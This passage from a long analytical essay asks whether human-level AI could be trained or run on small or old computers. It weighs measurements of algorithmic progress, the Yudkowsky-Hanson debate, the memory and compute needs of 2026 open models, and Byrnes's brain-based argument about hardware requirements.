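Their fitted curves show how this works. A language model's error is a measure of how badly it predicts the next word-piece. The error can't fall below about 1.9 on their text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. If C is the training compute in FLOP, the error above that floor is:

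LSTM: 39.7 × C^−0.067

Early transformer: 74.9 × C^−0.089

With 10^16 FLOP, the transformer's error is 2.8 above the floor. An LSTM needs 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP to do as well, so the transformer is 14 times as efficient. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly what a notable model used in 2023, the transformer's error is 0.8 above the floor. To match that, an LSTM would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 1,400 times as much. The designs are the same in both comparisons, but the transformer's efficiency advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

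The table applies the same curves to a year's training on the old desktops.

| Computer or budget | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need to match it | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 desktop, one year | 1.3 × 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^17 | 15 times |
| 2008 desktop, one year | 3.2 × 10^18 | 2.9 × 10^20 | 90 times |
| Notable model of 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1,400 times |

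The most important invention in the recent history of language models would have let a 1996 desktop do the work of fifteen, but the desktop would still have produced a very poor language model.

Another scale-dependent improvement came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and the amount of training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended spending extra compute mostly on more parameters. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula by which this change saves no compute at about 10^19 FLOP but makes training 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

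Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM for 2023 models. The transformer and the new division of compute account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. At only 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of perhaps 20 times, less than hardware improves in a typical decade.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the share may be even larger. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word-piece. Forethought cites other experiments in which this gain grew with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP in another.

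These results suggest that the rapid progress of the past decade would not carry over to small machines. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the finding as a gain of 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest. At 1.5 times a year, Cotra's medium-horizon estimate would take more than a century to fall to the amount of computation a 1996 desktop can do in a year, compared with nearly forty years at threefold a year.

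### Doubts about the measurements

The LSTM curve is the weakest part of the calculation. Ho notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so any statement about the largest models requires an enormous extrapolation. Small errors in the exponents therefore change the result a great deal. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured error at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. They also concede that developers have spent years learning to train large transformers, while hardly anyone has worked on large LSTMs. LSTMs might do better with as much attention.

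Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their historical records, but when they let the exponents change over time, the change was very small, and they left it out of their main model. Their data came from real models rather than controlled experiments, so the effect may have been hard to separate from everything else that changed. The experiments are better evidence here, but only within the range they covered.

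That is the relevant range for old desktops. A 1996 desktop could do 10^16 FLOP in less than a year, and a 2008 desktop could do 10^17 in twelve days. The doubts about extrapolation hardly affect the finding that gains are modest at this scale, though they make the size of the gains at larger scales less certain.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from better training text. Developers used to train on almost anything from the web, but now they filter it heavily and add text written by other models. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of better data themselves. They relied on published estimates that it reduces the computing power needed by at most about a factor of three.

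*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and Han, compares the effects of better training recipes and better text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a typical published recipe for building a model and a typical public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, about three years' work for a 2008 desktop, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Changing both together made it about 15 times as efficient, a gain of 1.57 times a year.

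So two quite different experiments found about the same rate of progress on small training runs.

| Measurement | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | recognizing photographs as well as AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Patel and Han | language models, up to 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language models, small training runs | 1.5 times |
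| Gundlach and colleagues | language models, largest training runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | language models of all sizes, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Ho's later best guess | leading models, all stages of training | 10 times |

The second Gundlach figure comes from the revised paper and is a little lower than the one Cunningham and colleagues give. Some of the other differences arise because the measurements include different things. Ho's tenfold guess, for example, covers the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason through problems, while the small experiments leave those stages out.

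Better data may even help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and so gains a lot from careful selection, while a large one can absorb almost everything. This makes progress at small scale look more promising, but McCarthy and Yudkowsky, who thought people lacked the right program, had a different kind of progress in mind. A model trained on the best text of 2025 depends on the writing of millions of people and on the other computers that sorted it, which a clever algorithm in 1996 would not have supplied.

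Compute doesn't fully explain the performance of the most advanced models either. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that people didn't judge Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspected that Grok 4 lacked improvements that other companies had found. Ho also observed that AI had become more capable over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent improvements can't explain that, but better data or better methods for the later stages of training could.

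### What developers were looking for

The most serious objection to using this record as evidence against small machines is that developers weren't trying to make small machines work. Cunningham and colleagues write that progress in algorithms has historically depended on continued growth in compute. But that may be partly because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it well. A company that plans to use ten times as much compute next year will prefer a method that works well at that scale, even if it doesn't help on a home computer. If compute had stopped growing in 2008, researchers might have found different methods.

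Companies have good reasons to make finished models cheap to run, but they seem to have almost no reason to look for the best model that a single desktop could train in a year. The slow progress at 10^16 FLOP therefore reflects what researchers found while working mostly at other scales.

Researchers have often worked at small scale because small experiments are cheap. Academic groups with little compute also had good reason to look for methods that would let them compete with large companies. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues removed one by one helped about as much in small models as in larger ones, so developers hadn't ignored methods that work on small machines, but those methods saved little computing power.

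A researcher with little compute might also throw away a scale-dependent improvement because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, it may look unimpressive or even do harm in a small test. Forethought argues that researchers with a lot of compute would have found the transformer hard to miss, since on a large enough machine even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM. This supports the view that more compute makes good methods easier to find, but it doesn't apply to a method that works best on a small machine, which researchers could recognize there at once.

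### How the forecasters did

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviews the debate between the two men and scores the predictions that events had since tested. It scores them by which man's followers would have been more surprised by what happened. On whether algorithms matter much more than compute, it scores Yudkowsky as "quite wrong" and Hanson as right.

The main evidence is the growth in compute since AlexNet. Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and the reviewer thinks nearly every advance depended on that growth. Even companies that try to use little compute use far more than Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. Keen Technologies, a small AI company, still needs the kind of workstation that can outpace the fastest supercomputer of 2008 at the low-precision arithmetic neural networks use.

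The reviewer also went too far in writing that algorithms without huge compute had achieved "approximately nothing". Stockfish is a clear counterexample in chess, and AlexNet used no more computation than a good 2008 desktop could have done in a week or two. But the claim is nearly true of systems that can converse, write programs and reason about many subjects, which are much closer to what the debate was about.

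The reviewer puts Hanson slightly ahead overall, but clearly sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc, the project to enter common sense by hand, which Hanson thought was promising. The reviewer found mixed evidence on how much AI would need the accumulated knowledge of human civilization. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky counted in his favor, but GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written.

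Readers disputed some of the scores, but few disputed this one. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had an obvious advantage on how soon AI would come and how general its designs would be, and Hanson an equally obvious one on the importance of compute and huge investments. Another asked whether a 13-billion-parameter model that matched an older one ten times its size, with a tenth of the training, would count as a win for Yudkowsky. It would be evidence that methods matter, which Hanson had never denied, but it wouldn't show that they matter more than compute, because developers have generally used such efficiency gains to build better models with all the compute they have.

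In 2022, a critic on another forum had made the broader complaint that people trusted Yudkowsky's forecasts too much. One of the critic's examples was Yudkowsky's confidence that AI would arrive suddenly, in one place, and without much compute. Another was his forecast, from around 2000, that his own team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". There, too, Yudkowsky assumed that existing or nearly existing computers would be enough.

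One defender called the complaint about Yudkowsky's early forecast unfair because Yudkowsky was barely an adult when he made it, described it as only a guess, and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002. But the defender thought Yudkowsky's view about compute was "approximately correct" rather than a youthful mistake, and still expected AI progress to be sudden. He also cited Christiano as saying that Hanson's predictions looked especially bad, then corrected himself, saying Christiano thought Hanson did better on how sudden and how competitive progress would be.

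The critic later conceded that the examples were cherry-picked and didn't establish how far people should trust Yudkowsky overall, but still thought the arguments for a sudden arrival had large gaps in the early 2000s, when Yudkowsky was already confident. Another commenter replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record. That may be a good reason to take Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, but it doesn't help decide whether this one is true.

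### The forecast and the possibility

Yudkowsky's defense in 2021 was that recent progress has depended on compute because of the "cognitive limitations of the researchers". The 2023 reviewer parodied this as the view that "everyone is too stupid to program human-level AI on a 2008 computer". Yudkowsky's explanation is consistent with what he had said since 2008, when he blamed the lack of AI on a lack of insight, though it does sound like an excuse.

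Companies with enormous computers took the lead in AI, using methods that improved as they added compute. This counts heavily against a forecast that many people drew from the claim about old computers, namely that a few people with the right insights and ordinary hardware would overtake everyone else.

Deep learning's record can't refute the claim that a human-level program could run on a 2008 desktop, because training compute measures what it took to find today's models, not what the best program needs. Yudkowsky now wants governments to restrict large clusters of chips, which would push researchers towards better algorithms, so the reviewer was unsure whether he had partly changed his mind. But someone can believe both that a method needing much less compute exists and that researchers are more likely to build a dangerous AI by brute force before they find it.

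The record does make the possibility somewhat less likely. A method that trained equally good models with a thousandth of the compute would be worth many billions of dollars. Thousands of able people have looked for such savings, using most of their employers' research compute, and at small scale they have found gains of about 1.5 times a year. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had "specific ideas" for reaching general intelligence by a route other than adding layers to existing networks, and that these changed his estimate of its cost. He wouldn't describe them, because publishing them would be dangerous if they were right and pointless otherwise, so nobody else can count them as evidence.

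His defense at least leads to the prediction that if the researchers' limitations are the reason AI needs so much compute, better researchers should need much less of it. AI systems now do a growing share of the research. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for progress to speed up by itself, with no increase in compute or staff, each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since AI systems began to write software on their own, and that it is rising.

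## How much ability now runs on a small computer

Companies needed enormous computers to develop today's models, but running a finished model takes far less compute. The claim about old computers is about running the finished program, so the compute needed to run recent models supports it better than the compute used to train them does.

### The running cost of current models

On 4 December 2026 the Chinese internet company Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a language model that anyone can download. According to *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 智东西, the model scored 25 on an index of intelligence tests run by Artificial Analysis, higher than any other model with fewer than 150 billion parameters. Three of its closest rivals in size, Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B, each scored 20, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28.

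The new model is cheap to run because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain 256 small networks each, called experts, and send each word-piece through only nine of them. As TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) explains, the main model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion at a time. At two FLOP per parameter, the cost of writing faster than most people read is:

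3 × 10^9 parameters × 2 FLOP × 10 word-pieces per second = 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s

This is about 1/1,700 of the 10^14 operations per second that Moravec estimated for the brain. A 2008 desktop could do 10^11 operations per second at full speed. One user got 123 word-pieces a second from an RTX 3090, a 2020 graphics card. That takes 7.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s, about 2% of the card's theoretical maximum.

Much larger models also need little computing power by this standard. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them at a time, according to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026). The table compares four downloadable models. The last column gives the space each takes up if every parameter is compressed to four bits, which is common on home computers.

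| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per word-piece | FLOP/s at ten word-pieces a second | Fraction of 10^14 | Memory at four bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 57 billion | 3 billion | 6 × 10^10 | 1/1,700 | 29 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 6 × 10^10 | 1/1,700 | 13 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 5.4 × 10^11 | 1/190 | 14 GB |
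| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 1.9 × 10^12 | 1/50 | 1.2 TB |

The first figure for Qwen4 is the total that Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, lists. Most of the extra 22 billion parameters form a table of values for short runs of word-pieces. The table takes up space, but the model needs almost no calculation to look up its values.

None of these models is a human-level mind, so the figures don't refute Moravec's estimate. But the models can hold a conversation, translate and write working software. Anyone who thought a machine would have to match the brain to do these things was wrong by a factor of at least fifty, and probably hundreds.

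Vision takes much more computation than text. Qwen4 also accepts pictures, and models of this kind often turn a large picture into about a thousand units, each of which takes as much computation to process as a word-piece. Processing ten such pictures a second, the rate Moravec assumed for human sight, would take 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, more than half his estimate for the whole brain. Smaller pictures would take less, and a better program might skip most of each picture. Still, the calculation supports Moravec's view that old computers looked far more adequate for reasoning than for seeing.

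### Memory usually runs out first

An old desktop's memory is a greater obstacle to running these models than its speed. The next table shows how many four-bit parameters would fit in the memory of typical home computers if it held nothing else.

| | 1996 desktop | 2008 desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 32 MB | 4 GB |
| Parameters that fit in working memory | 64 million | 8 billion |
| Hard disk | 2 GB | 500 GB |
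| Parameters that fit on the disk | 4 billion | 1 trillion |

A 2008 desktop could have stored Qwen4 on its disk but not in its working memory. At full speed, it would have taken 0.06 seconds to do the arithmetic for one word-piece, but 15 seconds to read the 1.5 gigabytes of parameters involved from a disk at 100 megabytes a second. Some large servers of 2008 could be fitted with 128 gigabytes of working memory, enough to hold the whole model.

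The desktop could have run a smaller model at a useful speed. A 4-billion-parameter model, such as the one in Qwen's earlier 3.5 series, takes up two gigabytes. The processor could in theory produce 12 word-pieces a second, but reading the parameters from memory at 10 gigabytes a second would limit it to five. If the program reached only 3% of the processor's full speed, as hobbyists' programs did on a Pentium, it would produce a word-piece about every three seconds, which is slow, but many people in 2008 would have waited for the answers.

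On a 1996 desktop, the same model would fill the disk and take about seven hours to write a hundred-word answer. The program could avoid using the disk only if the model had 64 million parameters or fewer.

Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, had about 100 terabytes of memory, enough for dozens of copies of Qwen3.8-Max. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it could in theory have produced 5,000 word-pieces a second. The largest computers of that year were therefore already powerful enough to run a program that could discuss most subjects and write software, but no such program existed yet.

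People now have several ways around the shortage of memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes running a 748-billion-parameter model on a single gaming card with the help of a large amount of the computer's main memory. Stevens (2026), in *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, ran a 150-billion-parameter model on an ordinary laptop without a usable graphics chip by fetching parts of the model, called experts, from the drive as needed. Reading the data for 200 word-pieces from the drive took less than eleven seconds. This works because modern solid-state drives are tens of times faster than the hard disks of 2008.

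Another way is to store each parameter even more crudely. Bonsai 2 27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B, allows each parameter only three values and fits in 7.2 gigabytes. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, found that it ran 1.8 times as fast as the four-bit version but got 12 of 47 items right on one test, compared with 19 for the four-bit version. All the lost marks came from one field of the answer, so the smaller version would have been much worse for a user who needed that field.

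### How fast ability moves to small machines

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the performance of the best AI systems becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. The original analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, found that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the scores the world's best models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

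*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of this fall came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, which would not help someone with an old computer. The study also found that much of the recent progress on advanced tests required more expensive models.

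Ability per parameter is a better measure for an old computer because it shows how much a fixed amount of memory can do. In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University called this "capability density". They estimated how many parameters a model from a reference family would need to match the score of the model being measured, then divided that by the measured model's actual number of parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model, for example, has a density of 2.

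According to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), Xiao and colleagues used 29 open models and fitted a curve to the densest released up to each date. They found that density, or ability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, a model would need only about a twelfth as many parameters to match the score of one released a year earlier.

If the trend continued from Qwen4's 35 billion main parameters, a model with the same scores would need only 64 million after about two and a half years, and would fit in the working memory of a 1996 desktop. But the same trend would reach a single parameter within ten years, so it must stop at some point. Whether very old computers could run such a model depends on how small models can get before it does.

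One limit on small models is how many facts they know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, scores for models of a fixed size would also have risen about 15 points a year. They rose about 1.6 points a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On reasoning tests, however, ability per parameter doubled about every three and a half months.

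Developers have learned to fit much more reasoning into a small model but hardly any more facts. At four bits per parameter, Qwen4's main model holds about 140 times as much information as Landauer thought a person learns in a lifetime. Much of it is knowledge that no single person has, so a human-level mind could do without most of it, which helps the claim about old computers. But nobody knows how much of its reasoning ability a model would keep without those facts, since it can't reason about diseases or contracts unless it knows something about them.

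### Whether the scores overstate small models

Small models' scores depend heavily on the test. 智东西 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an older Alibaba model with over 100 billion parameters, by 61.8 to 58.7 on one software engineering test but lost to it by 16.1 to 27.1 on another. The smaller model did better on medical questions but worse on difficult science questions, multi-step professional work, and operating a computer through typed commands.

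Inkling 2 Mini shows how a good score can mislead. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released it in November 2026, and it beat Qwen3.8-27B on most of the published programming tests. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that the first independent test of real programming work ranked it lower because it read the code but did not edit any files, a failure that would be unusual in a person with the same knowledge of programming.

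Some comparisons with famous older models rest on little evidence. In the blog post *Gemma 4 vs GPT-4o*, the investor Tunguz says that a free Google model that runs on a phone matches GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. Tunguz calculates that the number of parameters needed for this level of performance fell by a factor of 450 in 23 months. The calculation relies on scores from a single test of short programming exercises and on an estimate of GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has never published. The phone model may well match GPT-4o on short exercises but have far less knowledge.

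Small models also tend to make up for their size by writing more. Models now usually reason in text before they answer, and each word-piece of reasoning takes as much computation as a word-piece of the answer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the model 52 points on an earlier and easier version of the index, compared with a median of 9 for open models of similar size. The model wrote 160 million word-pieces to get that score, compared with a median of 43 million. At 54 billion FLOP per word-piece, its output alone took 8.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Running at full speed, a 2008 desktop would have needed almost three years to produce that output, and a 1996 desktop nearly 700.

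### Where small models get their ability

Producing a small model usually takes a great deal of computation on large machines. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ordinary text shows the small model only which word-piece came next. A large model can also supply the probability of every possible next word-piece, or a worked solution to a problem that the small model could not have solved. The small model then learns from these outputs without repeating the computation that produced them.

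Developers may also train a small model on far more text than would minimize the cost of training alone, because they will recover the extra cost when millions of people run it. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 30 trillion word-pieces, a typical amount for recent models, takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A 2008 desktop would need about 170,000 years to do this, not counting the computation used by larger models that may have written or selected some of the text. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B less than three weeks after the 2.4-trillion-parameter flagship of the same family.

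These models are therefore good evidence that a very capable program can be small, but poor evidence that anyone could have found it with a small computer. The same caution applies to measurements of how quickly AI gets cheaper. A commenter on the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* explained that "catch-up" progress measures the cost of reaching a level of ability already reached by someone else. Developers catching up can learn from the model they are trying to match. The first developers to reach that level had no such model, and neither did anyone in 1996.

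Distillation is also some evidence for the claim about old computers. If a small model can learn to do much of what a large one does, the large one was not using most of its parameters efficiently. Large models may need the extra parameters mainly during training. But no distilled small model has yet matched the best large ones, and the gap is widest in factual knowledge and long tasks.

### Very small networks that solve puzzles

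A few very small networks have learned to reason, in a narrow sense, without being trained by a larger model. The best known is the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters and two layers. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced it as a simpler version of an earlier design with 27 million parameters.

The network's main test was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The network solved 45% of the test puzzles and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that both scores were higher than those of most large language models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, though the network had less than 0.01% of their parameters.

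The network does this by using its few parameters many times. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a contest that gave the work its top paper award, explains the procedure:

1. The network starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a set of numbers that serves as scratch paper.
2. It updates the scratch paper several times, each time taking account of the puzzle, the current answer and what is already on the scratch paper.
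3. It uses the scratch paper to revise the answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes.

The earlier design used one network for the scratch paper and another for the answer. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) notes that the newer design uses a single network for both, which saves parameters, and still scores higher.

This design saves memory by doing more calculation, which suits a computer with little memory. At one byte per parameter, the network would take up 7 megabytes and fit easily in a 1996 desktop's memory. The largest ARC grids have 900 squares, so one pass over a grid that size takes about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP, or half a minute at the desktop's full speed. Sixteen rounds with at least two passes each would take at least a quarter of an hour, and probably a few hours. So a 1996 home computer loaded with the trained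 network could have solved some puzzles that large language models failed in early 2025.

But the network can only solve puzzles, and it needs separate training for each kind, such as Sudoku or mazes. It can't read a question, hold a conversation or explain its answer. On ARC it receives a learned label for each puzzle, so it has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can attempt that puzzle. A person can understand the examples within a minute, with no special training. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examines how much the network's score depends on these labels and on extra computation during the test.

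Developers have tried a similar trick in language models, with modest results. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* describes Nanbeige 4.2 3B, a small model that runs each word-piece through the same 22 layers twice. This doubles the calculation without using more memory. Its developers found that further passes barely helped and made training much slower. Repetition apparently can't replace most of the parameters a language model needs, perhaps because so many of them store knowledge, and a second pass doesn't add any.

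### The cost of running many copies

The figures above are for running one copy of a model that writes at about reading speed. The most capable AI systems of late 2026 often use much more computation on a hard problem, running many copies for hours or days to try different approaches and check one another's results.

A thousand copies of a model like Qwen3.8-Max, each writing ten word-pieces a second, would need 1.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is 19 times Moravec's estimate for a brain and about twice what Roadrunner could do. A 2008 desktop would take about 50 years to do one day of this work, which is 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

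What the copies achieve determines whether this compute should be counted as running one mind or a thousand. If together they do in a day what a research institute does in a year, they should be compared with the institute's whole staff, and the compute per mind is still far below the brain's. If they need a thousand attempts to do what one good mathematician would do, the whole 1.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s is the compute for one mind, which counts against the claim. In practice the answer varies with the problem. A single copy can write a short program faster than any person, but many copies may still fail at a long job that one careful employee would finish.

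## Whether a far cheaper method remains to be found

Small models get much of their ability from large ones, so anyone who expects people to develop a superhuman mind on a modest computer has to expect a different way of learning. Yudkowsky still thought one was possible in a conversation with Ngo published in 2022. He said a superintelligent programmer could probably get human-quality thought at human speed out of a 286. He wouldn't be surprised if human programmers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995, though he didn't know whether getting close would take "more like a hundred years or a thousand years". His guess about the hardware had hardly changed since 2008, but it is of little use for forecasting if the program would take centuries to find.

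Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who shared the prize for checking Cannell's physics, quotes this exchange in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do science as well as John von Neumann.) Byrnes thought it hardly mattered whether a 1995 computer would be enough, because if such an AI can run on a gaming PC, it is already too late to keep it out of people's hands. He therefore asked whether one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, would be enough.

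### Byrnes's argument from the brain

In 2025 Byrnes argued that a card of this kind would probably be enough to train the AI as well as run it. He noted that language models could not think of a business, found it and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, and he expected that they never would, however much compute and engineering went into them. People can do this with no help from any other species, so some algorithm can do it, and he concluded that language models were the wrong kind of algorithm.

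Byrnes's evidence for a better kind of method is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units with roughly six layers each. He thinks that the cortex starts out almost random and runs one general learning method throughout. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, along with the design of the rest of the body. Evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people, yet people with the same brain design went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes says this design has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

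He also thinks this method needs far fewer examples. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a language model trained on no text would never start to write. A commenter replied that artificial agents in a 2017 experiment developed symbols to communicate with one another without seeing any human language. But those symbols formed only a small vocabulary for simple tasks, which is much less complex than a sign language.

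Byrnes guessed that the new method would need a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, could have done that much computation in under eight months, while a desktop from that year would have needed over 6,000 years.

Byrnes expected little warning before superintelligence. Language models become useful quickly by imitating people, but a method that learns for itself has to do most of its learning before it equals a person, as AlphaZero did at board games. It would therefore attract little attention until it could do things that language models couldn't. After that, he thought, reaching superintelligence might take no more than thirty person-years of research and at most two years.

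The argument from the genome is good evidence that some powerful learning method has a short description. But a method with a short description can still need a vast amount of computation. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* guesses that a program to train and run a transformer would fit in 64 kilobytes, yet companies now train transformers on the largest computers in the world. So even if the brain's method is simple, that doesn't show it needs little computation. To argue that it does, Byrnes relies on an estimate of how much computation the brain does.

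### How he arrived at one graphics card

Byrnes started from Carlsmith's estimate based on the signals that cross the brain's synapses. He thought its upper figures were too cautious and settled on 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second, counting one FLOP per signal. He then argued that the figure could be reduced further, perhaps a hundredfold, because a program that uses the brain's method needn't imitate neurons. He admitted that he didn't justify the size of this reduction.

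Taken literally, these figures imply a requirement of only 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s, about what a 2008 desktop could do with or without a good graphics card. Byrnes allowed for much more, calling 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper limit. He noted that an RTX 4090 delivers 8.3 × 10^13 and gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card would run a human-level AI at human speed. This estimate assumed three years of work on efficiency after people learned how to build such an AI.

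A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepted its count of signals but not its comparison with a graphics card. A graphics card reaches full speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic, in which it uses every number it loads, but only a small share of the brain's synapses carry a signal at any moment. A program with the same pattern would leave most of the card idle unless somebody found a way to rearrange the work.

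Memory is a bigger problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes, equivalent to 100 bits a second for 25 years. That rate is fifty times the one Landauer measured, but the total is far less than one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Byrnes later raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so at the new limit much of that information would have to be kept in the PC's slower main memory. Even the old limit of 10 gigabytes was five times the size of a typical 1996 hard disk. Cannell thought that memory constraints would force developers to train such an AI on about a thousand cards.

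Byrnes's training figures aren't quite consistent either. He wrote that training on a single gaming card might take many months, but 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take almost eight years at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Ten of the H100 chips that companies use for AI could do it in about three weeks, which is closer to what he expected.

He listed the ways he might be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thought the most likely was that researchers would miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with more computing power, which is close to what his critics expect.

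### Whether such a method is near

Commenters mainly objected that, even if Byrnes was right about language models, nothing suggested a replacement was coming soon. Neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's algorithm. One commenter wrote that forecasts of short timelines for AI exist only because language models have done so well, so people should expect a long wait if the models stall. Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years and said that nobody knew.

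Another commenter saw the falling price of compute as a reason to expect progress anyway. In 2025 a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000, and the commenter expected the price to fall to $30,000 within five years. Many more people could then try new ideas at that scale. Even so, the commenter put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at only about 20% if current methods stalled. The argument that cheap hardware leads people to the right algorithm is closer to Moravec's view than to McCarthy's.

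Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer that match it but don't clearly beat it, and commenters also disagreed about what this means. One took it to suggest that all these designs were near a common limit and that most remaining gains would come from scale. Another replied that the designs might share a limit because they all belong to the same general approach, and that an algorithm from outside that approach might not have the same limit. A third thought it contradictory to use the brain as evidence for a simple core, since the brain looks messier than a language model.

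Byrnes conceded that people rarely overlook such a profitable method for long, but he thought it did happen, and gave wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of things people could have invented much earlier. He also said that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might still turn out to have a short proof, even though it carried a million-dollar prize and mathematicians had failed to prove it since 1859. A proof was found in November 2026 with the help of AI, so people can fail for generations to find a result that exists.

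That proof also counts against another part of Byrnes's forecast. He expected language models to help research about as much as search engines and programming tools do, and not to work as researchers themselves. But Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). If a method that needs far less computation exists, current AI systems, which run on very large computers, may therefore be the ones to find it.

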